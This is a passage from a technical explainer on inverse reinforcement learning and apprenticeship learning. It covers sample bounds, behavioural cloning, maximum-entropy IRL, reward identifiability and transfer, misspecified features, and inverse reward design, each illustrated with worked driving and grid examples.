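where W is the largest permitted Euclidean length of the weights, and a sample is the feature vector at one randomly chosen moment. The number of features doesn't appear, because the analysis treats the Euclidean length of the feature vector as a constant. That is fair for the 64 block indicators, only one of which equals 1 at a time. If all 64 could equal 1 together, the length would be 8.

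Moulin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which holds even if the learner can interact with the environment without limit. It therefore also covers learners that know the transition probabilities, like Abbeel and Ng's. The proof uses two states, one with a higher reward than the other, and an expert who spends only slightly more than half the time in the better one. Identifying the better state is like detecting a coin's bias. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, this takes on the order of 10,000 tosses.

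Even with perfect knowledge of the expert's features, the learner also needs at least on the order of k/(ε(1−γ))² trials in the environment, where k here counts the features of both rewards and transitions. In a two-state example, the learner knows which state the expert prefers but still has to find out which action leads to it. Learning from features alone, without any access to the environment, is impossible.

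### A separate reward for every state

With one indicator feature per cell, the log k formula gives about 2,680 demonstrations for the grid of 16,384 cells and only 3,500 for a grid of a million. But the resulting guarantee can be meaningless, because the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1. If half the cells of the smaller grid have equal rewards and the others have none, each reward is at most 1/8,192. No policy can then earn more than 1/8,192 of the nominal maximum, so every policy is within the permitted loss of a tenth of that maximum.

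If the reward is instead a table with values of up to 1 in every cell, the possible loss is the sum of the errors over all the cells. After multiplication by 1−γ, this sum is typically at most √(|S|/m), so the number of demonstrations needed is again proportional to the number of states. Keeping this bound below 0.05 takes about 6.6 million demonstrations on the smaller grid and 400 million on the larger one.

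These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, but they haven't been proven to be the minimum. The lower bound of Moulin and colleagues doesn't establish whether fewer would be enough, because its example has only two states. Syed notes that an apprentice with an indicator feature and its negative for every state must mimic the expert.

All these results are about performing as well as the expert. Without further information, the learner cannot recover the table itself from any number of demonstrations, because an all-zero table is always consistent with the behaviour too.

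### When behavioural cloning needs less data

Behavioural cloning uses the expert's actions, which feature matching ignores. The learner starts with a class Π of candidate policies and picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed this for episodes of fixed length with a total reward between 0 and R. If the expert's choices are deterministic and Π contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

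8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / m.

The cloner needs no reward features and no transition probabilities. Halving the loss only doubles the number of demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues show that a cloner's loss doesn't compound over a long episode, by looking at whole episodes. A cloner can lose reward only in episodes where it departs from the expert at least once, and it loses at most R in each. They show that such departures are equally likely whether the cloner or the expert is acting, so the expert's recordings are enough to keep them rare. In older analyses, the loss seemed to grow with the square of the episode's length, because a cloner that makes one mistake can end up in states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

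The number of states can return through the size of Π. If Π contains every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, log |Π| is |S| log |A|, which is about 22,700 for the 128-by-128 grid with four actions. The following numbers of demonstrations suffice at 95% confidence, for rewards between 0 and 1:

| Permitted loss, as a share of the maximum | Matching 64 features | Cloning, one million candidate policies | Cloning, every policy on the grid |
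|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,400 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 14,000 | 18 million |

If the learner can narrow the expert's policy down to a million candidates, cloning needs about as many demonstrations as feature matching at the looser accuracy and one eleventh as many at the stricter one. If the learner has to allow for every policy, feature matching needs far fewer at both accuracies. Like the earlier bounds, these figures are more useful for comparing how the number of demonstrations grows than for planning an experiment.

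This also explains Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment. The learner that mimicked the expert cell by cell was cloning with the full class of tabular policies, while the two learners that used block policies were cloning with much smaller classes that didn't contain the expert's policy.

If the expert acts randomly, cloning's loss in general shrinks only with 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, as with feature matching. For deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues also prove that if each step can earn up to 1, no imitation method can guarantee a loss below a constant times the episode length divided by m. This holds even with two states, two candidate policies and known transition probabilities. A linear reward model can't remove that limit, but it can help when the expert's policy is complicated.

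### Using actions without a policy class

*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) introduces Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning (SPOIL), a method that uses the expert's actions but makes no assumption about the expert's policy. SPOIL needs neither the transition probabilities nor any trials in the environment.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the learner's policy. By a standard identity, the expert's lead over the learner is proportional to the average gap between Q for the expert's action and Q for the learner's action, taken over the states the expert visits. The recordings contain all these states, so the learner doesn't need to work out which states its own policy would reach. Q is also unknown, but the method assumes that it is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, one step finds the Q that makes this gap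 largest, and another makes the learner more likely to take actions with high values under that Q.

For SPOIL, a number of expert samples proportional to k/((1−γ)⁴ε²) suffices, up to logarithms, however complicated the expert's policy is. Abbeel and Ng's bound has (1−γ)² in place of (1−γ)⁴. At γ = 0.99, SPOIL's bound is 10,000 times larger for the same k, ignoring constants and logarithms, because SPOIL is not given the transitions.

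SPOIL's assumption is also much stronger than assuming a linear reward, because Q must be linear in the features for every policy. The 64 block indicators don't satisfy it. Every cell in a block has the same reward, but a cell next to a valuable block is worth more than one on the far side, and a linear function of the indicators can't represent that difference.

Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL on a random problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. They used two experts, a policy with seven parameters and a three-layer neural network. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning did much worse when it had to search the class of networks.

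But the network expert had learned by copying the seven-parameter policy. A cloner restricted to seven-parameter policies would probably have managed well, so the test mainly shows the disadvantage of having to search a class of policies much larger than the behaviour requires. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that cloning should do better when the environment is more complex than the policy, and that such cases aren't unusual.

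### Faster rates for experts who act with some randomness

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study linear rewards under entropy regularisation, where the agent maximises its reward plus β times the entropy, or randomness, of its action choices. An optimal agent then takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, and each set of reward weights has exactly one optimal policy.

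Their method picks the weights that minimise

J(w) − w · μ̂(E),

where J(w) is the highest regularised value any policy can reach under w, and μ̂(E) is the estimate of the expert's features. As in 2004, the demonstrations enter only through this estimate. The slope of J at w is the vector of feature expectations of the optimal policy for w. At a minimum inside the permitted range of weights, the learner's features therefore match the estimate exactly.

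The theorem assumes independent demonstrations of a fixed number of steps, bounded features and weights, β above zero, and access to the MDP. It also assumes that any change in the weights changes the optimal behaviour. The expert doesn't have to visit every state, and there need not be a linear reward for which it is optimal. If there is none, the guarantee compares the learner with the best policy that a linear reward can produce.

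Once m passes a threshold, two errors shrink in proportion to 1/m. One is the squared error of the weights, in a norm that counts a direction more heavily the more it affects behaviour. The other is the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much more the learned policy's distribution over whole trajectories diverges from the expert's than the best available policy's does. If transitions are deterministic and the expert is optimal for some linear reward, these errors are of order βk/m and k/m respectively. The threshold can be high because its formula has β and the weakest effect of any weight change in the denominator.

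In this deterministic case, a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on βk/m for the weights by more than logarithmic factors, even if the learner already knows the weights to within an arbitrarily small region. With random transitions, the upper bound can be larger, and nobody knows whether a practical algorithm can close the gap.

The 1/m rate applies to a squared error, so it is consistent with the earlier limit of 1/ε² for feature data. The unsquared error in the weights still shrinks as 1/√m. The loss in value can shrink at the same rate, since these experts act randomly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present no experiments, so the size of the constants in practice is unclear.

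When transitions are deterministic, their method gives the same answer as cloning with Π set to all policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the features. In that case, a linear reward is a way of describing a small set of candidate policies. Cloning can reach the same k/m rate if action probabilities depend on k parameters in a similarly simple way.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend IRL when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning in the opposite case. Abbeel and Ng's grid fits the first case, because 64 numbers are enough to describe its reward but not the expert's policy.

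## Do the learned weights show what the expert wants?

The learned weights generally don't show what the expert wants, and apprenticeship learning doesn't require them to. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the learner's performance. Interpreting the weights as preferences, or reusing them in another environment, also requires a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward, and often demonstrations from more than one environment.

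### Weights as a classifier

In both of Abbeel and Ng's methods, the weights point from the learner's closest mixture of policies to the expert, so they are largest for the features on which the two still differ most. In the earlier road example, the expert used two equally good roads equally often. The projection method gave north twice the weight of south in one round (0.2 to 0.1), then gave south nearly twice the weight of north in the next (0.16 to 0.09).

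In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy the learner has tried. The planner then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's. Christiano thinks "reward function" is also a reasonable name, because the classifier should converge towards a test for successful human-like performance, but he prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

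Abbeel and Ng's driving weights fit this interpretation. For the middle-lane driver, the weight for the right lane was −0.51 and the weights for the two off-road positions were between −0.01 and −0.02. Since this driver never left the middle lane, these weights reflect only where the learner's mixture of policies spent its time at that stage. Of its time outside the middle lane, the mixture spent about 63% in the right lane and 3% off the road. If the weights were preferences, they would mean that the driver minded the right lane far more than leaving the road.

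Christiano's example is a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't work out how to. The classifier may then learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained on that rule tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Abbeel and Ng rule this out by assuming a planner that can optimise any linear reward. Christiano suggests that the human inspect the rule and stop collecting stars, so that the next classifier has to find some other difference.

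Christiano also points out that the method reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure. If a driver habitually keeps left, the learner will too, and the feature counts don't show whether the driver does so from habit or preference.

### Why many weights fit the same behaviour

Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of scale. Doubling all the weights does not change any ranking, so behaviour can reveal at most the ratios between the weights.

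Some changes to the ratios don't affect the optimal behaviour either. The five lane indicators in the driving experiment always sum to 1, because the car is in exactly one of the five positions. Adding a constant c to all five weights therefore adds c to the reward at every step and c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For the nice driver, adding 0.05 to each of the five learned weights makes them all positive without changing the optimal behaviour.

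Abbeel and Ng's five lane weights must sum to zero, because the algorithm computes them from the difference between two vectors whose lane entries have the same total. The published weights do sum to zero, up to rounding, in all five driving styles. Abbeel and Ng remark that the negative weights for driving off the road make intuitive sense, but some position would have a negative weight even if the driver liked all of them. Only the differences between the lane weights could show what the driver prefers.

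More generally, if v · μ(π) is the same for every policy π in an environment, adding a multiple of v to the weights changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Demonstrations in that environment therefore can't reveal the component of the expert's weights along v.

Other changes to the weights alter the values of policies, but not enough to change which policy is best. In the earlier two-driver example, an expert who chooses driver A over driver B shows only that the collision penalty is less than about 6.9 times the lane reward. A thousand more demonstrations of A would add no information. Ng and Russell's heuristics pick one reward from such a range without evidence that it is the expert's. Unlike with the lane constant, more evidence could help here, because the expert's choice when a third policy is also available might narrow the range.

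### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching leaves the behaviour ambiguous as well as the weights, since many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. Among all the probability distributions over whole paths that match the expert's feature expectations, their method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to giving all paths equal probability.

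Suppose that actions have certain outcomes and paths have limited length. Let φ(ζ) be the sum of the features along a path ζ, without discounting, and let φ̂ be the average of these sums over the expert's demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) φ(ζ) = φ̂ and Σ P(ζ) = 1,

where the sums run over all possible paths. Give each feature's constraint a Lagrange multiplier wᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero makes log P(ζ) equal to w · φ(ζ) plus a constant, so

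P(ζ | w) = exp(w · φ(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers act as reward weights, and the linear reward follows from the constraints without a separate assumption. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.72.

Finding w is the same as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

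L(w) = w · φ̂ − log Z(w),

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = φ̂ − Σ P(ζ | w) φ(ζ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert turns left less often than the model, the weight on left turns goes down. L is concave, so this procedure can't get stuck at a lesser peak. At a maximum the gradient is zero, so the features match and the learner performs as well as the expert under any linear reward. In a short abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey say that this near-expert performance holds "even when that exact reward function is unrecoverable".

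The earlier expert waits 40% of the time and takes each of two roads 30% of the time, and no useful reward makes this behavior optimal. The maximum-entropy method can start with zero weights, which give each option a probability of one third. The gradient is then 0.3 − 0.333 = −0.033 for each road, so both weights fall until they reach log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29. With these weights, waiting has a slightly higher reward than driving, and the model's probabilities exactly match the expert's frequencies.

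A real problem has far too many paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's feature counts as follows:

1. Work backwards from the end. For each state, add up the exponentiated rewards of all paths that continue from it.
2. Set the probability of each action to its share of that state's total.
3. Work forwards from the start with these probabilities to find the expected number of visits to each state.
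4. Multiply the visits by each state's features and add up the results.

This takes about as much work as a round of planning, and the learner has to repeat it after every change to the weights.

### What the method settles and what it assumes

The maximum-entropy method always returns a single distribution over behaviour, but that distribution may not be the expert's. In the earlier example, driver B switches lanes at random, while driver C tosses a coin once and stays in the chosen lane. On a two-lane road where a driver can pick either lane at every step, the method learns a weight of zero for both drivers and predicts a new coin toss at each step. This reproduces B's lane changes even if all the demonstrations came from C.

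The fitted weights also depend on an assumption about how the expert makes mistakes. If an expert takes the better of two paths 90% of the time, the fitted reward difference is log 9, or about 2.2. At 99% the difference is about 4.6, and if the expert never takes the worse path, no finite weights fit. The size of the weights therefore measures consistency. A careless driver with strong preferences and a careful driver with mild ones can produce the same data. Methods that include a noise level β, such as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, can recover only the ratio of w to β unless β is already known.

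The same behavior can lead to different weights under a different model of the expert's mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first turning. Their maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that adds noise to each action separately gives 50% to the path that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. If an expert took each path a third of the time, the maximum-entropy model would infer equal rewards, but the action-based model would infer higher rewards for the two paths that share a turning.

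When actions have random outcomes, the path formula is only an approximation. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, but their algorithm averages exponentiated rewards, which favours gambles. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The exponentiated rewards average 2.72 and 4.19, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 61% of the time, although both actions have an average reward of 1. As Osa and colleagues note, Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, addresses this. It bases each choice on expected future value, and in this example it would predict an even split.

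A noise model extracts more information about the reward from the same demonstrations than a model that assumes a perfect expert, because it uses the frequencies of the expert's actions to infer how much better one action is than another, not only which is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that two standard noise models, one of them maximum causal entropy, leave little ambiguity about the reward as long as it is used in the training environment. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert leaves more ambiguity and is not robust to any kind of misspecification, while the noise models tolerate several kinds.

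### Which directions behaviour can reveal

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test of which differences in the weights can show up in behaviour. As before, J(w) is the highest regularised value that any policy can reach under w. Let H(w) be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply J curves in each direction. Their corollary states that two weight vectors w and w′ lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when

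H(w)(w − w′) = 0.

The reason is easiest to see for a single direction v. The curvature in that direction is

v · H(w)v = (1/β) Σₜ E[ Aᵥ(sₜ, aₜ)² ],

where Aᵥ is the advantage of an action if v · φ were the whole reward, meaning how much more it earns in the long run than the policy's average choice in that state. The curvature is zero only if no action ever has an advantage. With the lane indicators and v = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), every action earns 1 per step, so all advantages are zero and the demonstrations can't determine the constant.

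Two kinds of reward change have this property, and so do their sums. The first affects only states that no policy can reach. For instance, nobody can learn how much a driver minds collisions on a road without traffic. The second is potential shaping, which adds ψ(s) minus the expected value of ψ at the next state, for some function ψ. In an episode of fixed length, with ψ set to zero at the end, the added terms cancel except for the value of ψ at the start, which no action can change.

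By the same corollary, the hidden directions are the same for every w. A designer can therefore find them before collecting any demonstrations, for example by computing H at w = 0, where the optimal policy picks actions at random.

Having few features helps rule out rewards that explain the expert's behavior without showing what the expert wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if every state and action can have its own reward, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities always explains the behavior perfectly. Under this reward, the agent takes each action for its own sake, regardless of what it leads to. A few features usually can't express such a reward, or most shaping terms. But the same paper warns that if the expert doesn't choose as the model assumes, the fitted reward may be well defined and still differ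 from the expert's own.

### Carrying the weights to a new environment

Hidden directions do no harm while the learner stays in the same environment, because any reward that fits ranks the policies there the same way. They matter when the transitions change, which is when a reward was supposed to be more useful than a copied policy.

For example, suppose a road network has a toll road, and the features are distance, entering the toll road and leaving it. The driver's true weights are −1 per mile, −1 for entering and 0 for leaving. All the demonstrated trips start and end off the toll road, so every trip that enters it also leaves it. The demonstrations therefore show that the two toll weights sum to −1, but not what each weight is. Maximum-entropy IRL that starts with both weights at zero always changes them by the same amount, so it returns −0.5 for each. These weights give the demonstrated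 trips the same rewards as the true weights do.

A petrol station then opens on the toll road, and the only other station is 0.7 miles further away. Driving to the new one means entering the toll road without leaving it, and the learned weights give that a penalty of 0.5. The planner therefore chooses the new station, although its true penalty is 1, compared with 0.7 for the other station. More demonstrations of the old trips would not have prevented this mistake.

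In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe when a learned reward transfers to a new environment. Each environment has an identifiable subspace, which contains the weight directions that behaviour there can reveal. The reward transfers only if the new environment's subspace overlaps enough with the old one's. In the example, the old trips reveal the sum of the toll weights, but the new choice depends on the entry weight alone.

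One environment is sometimes enough to recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the transitions for this, assuming entropy regularisation.

### Learning from several tasks

If the same expert acts in two environments, the learner can combine the evidence. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether this evidence determines the weights of a linear reward. Under entropy regularisation, the logarithm of each action probability, multiplied by the noise level, equals the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. These equations are linear, and their unknowns are the k weights and a value for each of the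 |S| states in each environment. If the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| + k, the solution is unique, and least squares finds it.

The test needs the expert's exact action probabilities. The lane indicators fail it for every pair of environments, because adding a constant to all five weights and adjusting the state values to match leaves the equations satisfied.

That failure is usually harmless. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove that two state rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. But their proof covers only tasks that never end. If a driver could end a trip early, adding 1 to the reward at every step would make longer trips more attractive.

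In their setting, a person has the same unknown reward in every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and each task adds a known reward of its own, such as one for parking. If the learner can design the tasks, which is rarely possible in practice, it can find the unknown reward by binary search. In each state, the person chooses between staying there forever and moving to a reference state where the reward is zero. Staying shows that the unknown reward plus the task's reward is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The learner then changes the task's rewards and has the person choose again. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards in every state, so seven demonstrations can find all rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are.

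If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward, since the same task could come up every time. In that case, it can repeat what the person did without knowing the reward. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's policy falls short by more than ε and the person has to demonstrate a better one. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

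With k features, the number of mistakes is at most 2k(k + 1) log(4√k/ε). For 15 features and ε = 0.1, on a scale where the unknown reward contributes between −1 and 1 to a policy's value, the bound is about 2,400. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to k log(1/ε).

Villin and colleagues study a more practical case, in which the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change the friction or mass of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that would add the most information about the directions in which that estimate is least certain. After the first phase, the loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion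 to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In their experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

This guarantee assumes that the reward is linear and that the learner knows the expert's noise level. In environments outside the list, some error can remain however much data the learner has, because some change to the weights may not affect the expert's behavior in any listed environment.

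### Demonstrators who fall short

A noise model allows for occasional mistakes, but it still treats frequent behaviour as evidence of high reward. That inference goes wrong if most of the demonstrators share a bad habit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise model with a supplied upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit.

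Suppose the true rewards are 0.4 for waiting, 0.6 for the north road and 0 for the south road. One demonstrator waits half the time and goes north otherwise, with a stated loss of at most 0.1. Another splits the time evenly between north and south, with a stated loss of at most 0.3. If the rewards for waiting and going north were swapped, the first demonstrator would still lose 0.1, but the second would lose 0.4, which exceeds the stated limit. The learner can therefore reject the swapped rewards, even though neither demonstrator follows the best policy of always going north.

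Kim and colleagues prove that, with suitable coverage, the best policy can be optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator comes close to it. They also construct cases where the demonstrators are nearly optimal but maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error, while the paper's own error bound becomes as small as desired.

The method depends on the stated limits, because a limit that is too low can rule out the true reward and one that is too high rules out very little. Even with correct limits, a constant reward always satisfies them, so Kim and colleagues still need an extra rule to pick a useful reward from the set, as Ng and Russell did.

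## What goes wrong when the features are wrong or missing?

The guarantees for feature matching assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the designer's features. When that assumption fails (misspecification), small errors in the reward cause only small losses. With larger errors, the apprentice can match every feature exactly and still do far worse than the expert, and nothing in the algorithm's output reveals the problem.

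### The cost of an error in the reward

Suppose that the true reward is

R(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s),

where e(s) is the part of the reward that the features miss in state s, and let η be the largest absolute value of e(s) in any state. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm then shows a "graceful degradation" of performance, with an extra loss at most proportional to η. They don't give the constant, but it is easy to derive. If the apprentice's policy π matches the expert's features to within ε, the expert's lead in value is

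w · (μ(E) − μ(π)) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) | expert ] − E[ Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) | π ]

≤ ε + η/(1−γ) + η/(1−γ)

= ε + 2η/(1−γ).

The extra loss is therefore at most 2/(1−γ) times η, the largest error in any state. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add a loss of 2 units, out of a maximum value of 100. As a share of the maximum value, the extra loss is at most 2η for any γ, so when η is 0.5 or more, the bound allows the apprentice to lose all of that value.

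Feature matching works for all admissible weights at once, so η is the error of the best linear approximation to the true reward. A constant error changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how policies compare.

Performance degrades gracefully when the reward is slightly wrong everywhere, but leaving out a feature usually gives a reward that is right in most states and badly wrong in a few. The apprentice's loss in performance then depends on how often it visits those few states compared with the expert, and matching the remaining features may do nothing to control this difference.

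### A cyclist whom no feature records

The fifteen features in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment describe the car's lane and its distance from other cars. Suppose a cyclist is also on the road and, at step five of each episode, is equally likely to be in the right lane or the middle lane. The expert sees the cyclist and always takes the other of these two lanes, so at that step the expert is in each of them half the time.

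Suppose an apprentice drives like the expert except at step five, where it tosses a coin to choose its lane. Its feature expectations exactly match the expert's, but it hits the cyclist in half of all episodes. Another apprentice that always steers into the cyclist's lane also matches the expert's feature expectations, and it hits the cyclist every time. If a collision has a true reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, the two apprentices lose 0.30 and 0.59 on average.

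The margin between expert and apprentice is zero in both cases, so the algorithm stops and reports success. More demonstrations would only confirm that the expert uses each lane half the time. The planner can't distinguish the three policies either, because they have the same value under any weights on these features.

Behavioural cloning could avoid this accident. The recordings show which lane the expert chose when the cyclist was on the right, and a cloner that observes the cyclist's position can learn to take the other lane. Feature matching discards that information when it reduces the recordings to averages. Adding a feature for hitting cyclists solves the problem, because the expert's total for it is zero and the apprentice has to match that.

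Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study the mismatch between what the expert cares about and what the learner can represent. Their "teaching risk" measures how bad a policy can be when it looks optimal to the learner. If this risk is small, standard IRL algorithms still find a nearly optimal policy. They suggest that the expert can reduce the risk by teaching the learner new features before giving more demonstrations. This requires an expert who knows which features the learner lacks.

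### Lane position as a single number

A feature can also record the right thing in the wrong form. Suppose that a designer codes lane position as one number, with 0 for the left lane, 0.5 for the middle and 1 for the right. The expert always drives in the middle, and the true reward is 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere. A mixed policy drives on the left in half of all episodes and on the right in the others. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the time spent changing lanes, the totals are:

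| | Position as one number | Middle-lane indicator | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, always in the middle | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Half left, half right | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture matches the position feature exactly but gets no reward. No useful weight on this feature could have led the planner to the middle lane, because a positive weight favours the right lane and a negative weight favours the left. A person who inspects the planner's policies one by one won't find a good one either.

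This example also shows that the factor of 2/(1−γ) can't be smaller. The best approximation to the true reward is a constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in every lane. The bound on the extra loss is then 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10, exactly what the apprentice loses.

Abbeel and Ng's separate indicator for each lane avoids the problem. Adding the square of the position as a second feature also avoids it, because the expert's total for the square is 2.5 and the mixture's is 5, so the mixture no longer matches the expert.

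### Rescaling the features

Features can be on the wrong scale even if they can express the true reward. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the learner's features have the same scale as those in the true reward.

In their example, two features have equal weights. The expert's total is 0 for the first feature and some positive number f for the second. The apprentice matches the second feature but falls short by ε on the first. If the true reward uses the first feature multiplied by λ₁ and the second multiplied by λ₂, the ratio of the apprentice's value to the expert's is

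1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/f.

With ε = 0.1 and f = 5, the apprentice earns 98% of the expert's value when the feature scales match those the learner assumed. If the first feature counts a hundred times as much as the learner assumed, the ratio of the apprentice's value to the expert's is −1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 in the learner's units. A designer who gets the units wrong by a factor of 100 breaks that condition, but can't check it because the true weights are unknown. An exact match would be safe in any units. In practice the match is approximate, so the units determine which errors the algorithm prioritizes.

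Neu and Szepesvári's alternative still adjusts reward weights, but it does so to match the expert's actions. For given weights, the learner solves the MDP and computes a policy that takes higher-value actions more often. It then measures the squared difference between this policy's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and changes the weights to reduce it. For a linear reward, each weight's effect on an action's value is easy to compute. It equals the value the action would have if that weight's feature were the whole reward and the agent kept following its current best policy.

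A learner can use a "natural gradient", which follows the steepest direction in the space of policies instead of the space of weights. With very small steps, the learner goes through the same sequence of policies however the designer scales the features.

They tested it on 10-by-10 grids with five random features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. In one test they replaced the features with random linear combinations of them, which can still express the true reward. In another they added noise of up to half of each feature's maximum. The average errors in the learned action probabilities were:

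| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Max-margin method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Linear combinations | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.070 |
| Noisy | 0.016 | 0.138 | 0.247 |

The evidence of harm is much stronger for noisy features than for rescaled ones. The max-margin method's error grew fivefold with noisy features. With rescaled features it rose from 0.047 to 0.070, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.148 in its results on the original features. The comparison also favours the gradient methods, because it scores every method by the quantity they minimise, even though a policy can differ from the expert's and earn just as much reward. But Neu and Szepesvári helped the max-margin method by reporting the best policy it found in 100 rounds.

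The gradient method lacks the guarantee on value. Neu and Szepesvári prove that the gradient exists for almost all weights and show how to compute it, but they don't bound the apprentice's loss.

### Stated weights as evidence

Designers who write the weights themselves sometimes forget something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt paths, and states a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes the stated reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

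Their solution is to treat the stated weights as evidence about the true ones. Let v be the stated weights and μ(v) the feature expectations of a robot that optimises v in the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer with true weights w states v with probability proportional to

exp(β w · μ(v)),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Designers therefore tend to state weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

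P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · μ(v)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w · μ(v′)) over all the weights v′ that the designer could have stated.

If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of μ is zero for every choice of weights. The lava weight then affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), so the robot's belief about it does not change. The robot learns how the designer values grass but stays uncertain about lava, even if the designer set the lava weight to zero.

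Uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's route. Suppose that each step has a reward of −0.1, a direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes eight steps. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample weights from its belief and plan for the worst ones. With a lava weight of −1, the total reward is −1.4 for the direct route and −0.8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

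Worst-case planning depends on how the designer codes the features. If the feature were 1 on ordinary ground and 0 on lava, the worst weight would penalise ordinary ground and drive the robot into the lava. The robot therefore has to measure each feature relative to a reference point. In tests, the average features from the training environment worked best as that reference point.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving the planning problem for every possible v′. One of their approximations runs maximum-entropy IRL as if the robot had seen β demonstrations with the features μ(v). In effect, the robot uses the stated reward to generate its own demonstrations in the training environment, then works out which other rewards would explain them.

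*Inverse Reward Design* used training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps with 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements of each cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the stated reward literally could enter lava that the classifier had labelled as a target. For inverse reward design, inference was harder because the labels aren't a linear function of the measurements, so the method had to find a linear reward that fitted the behaviour as well as estimate how uncertain that reward was.

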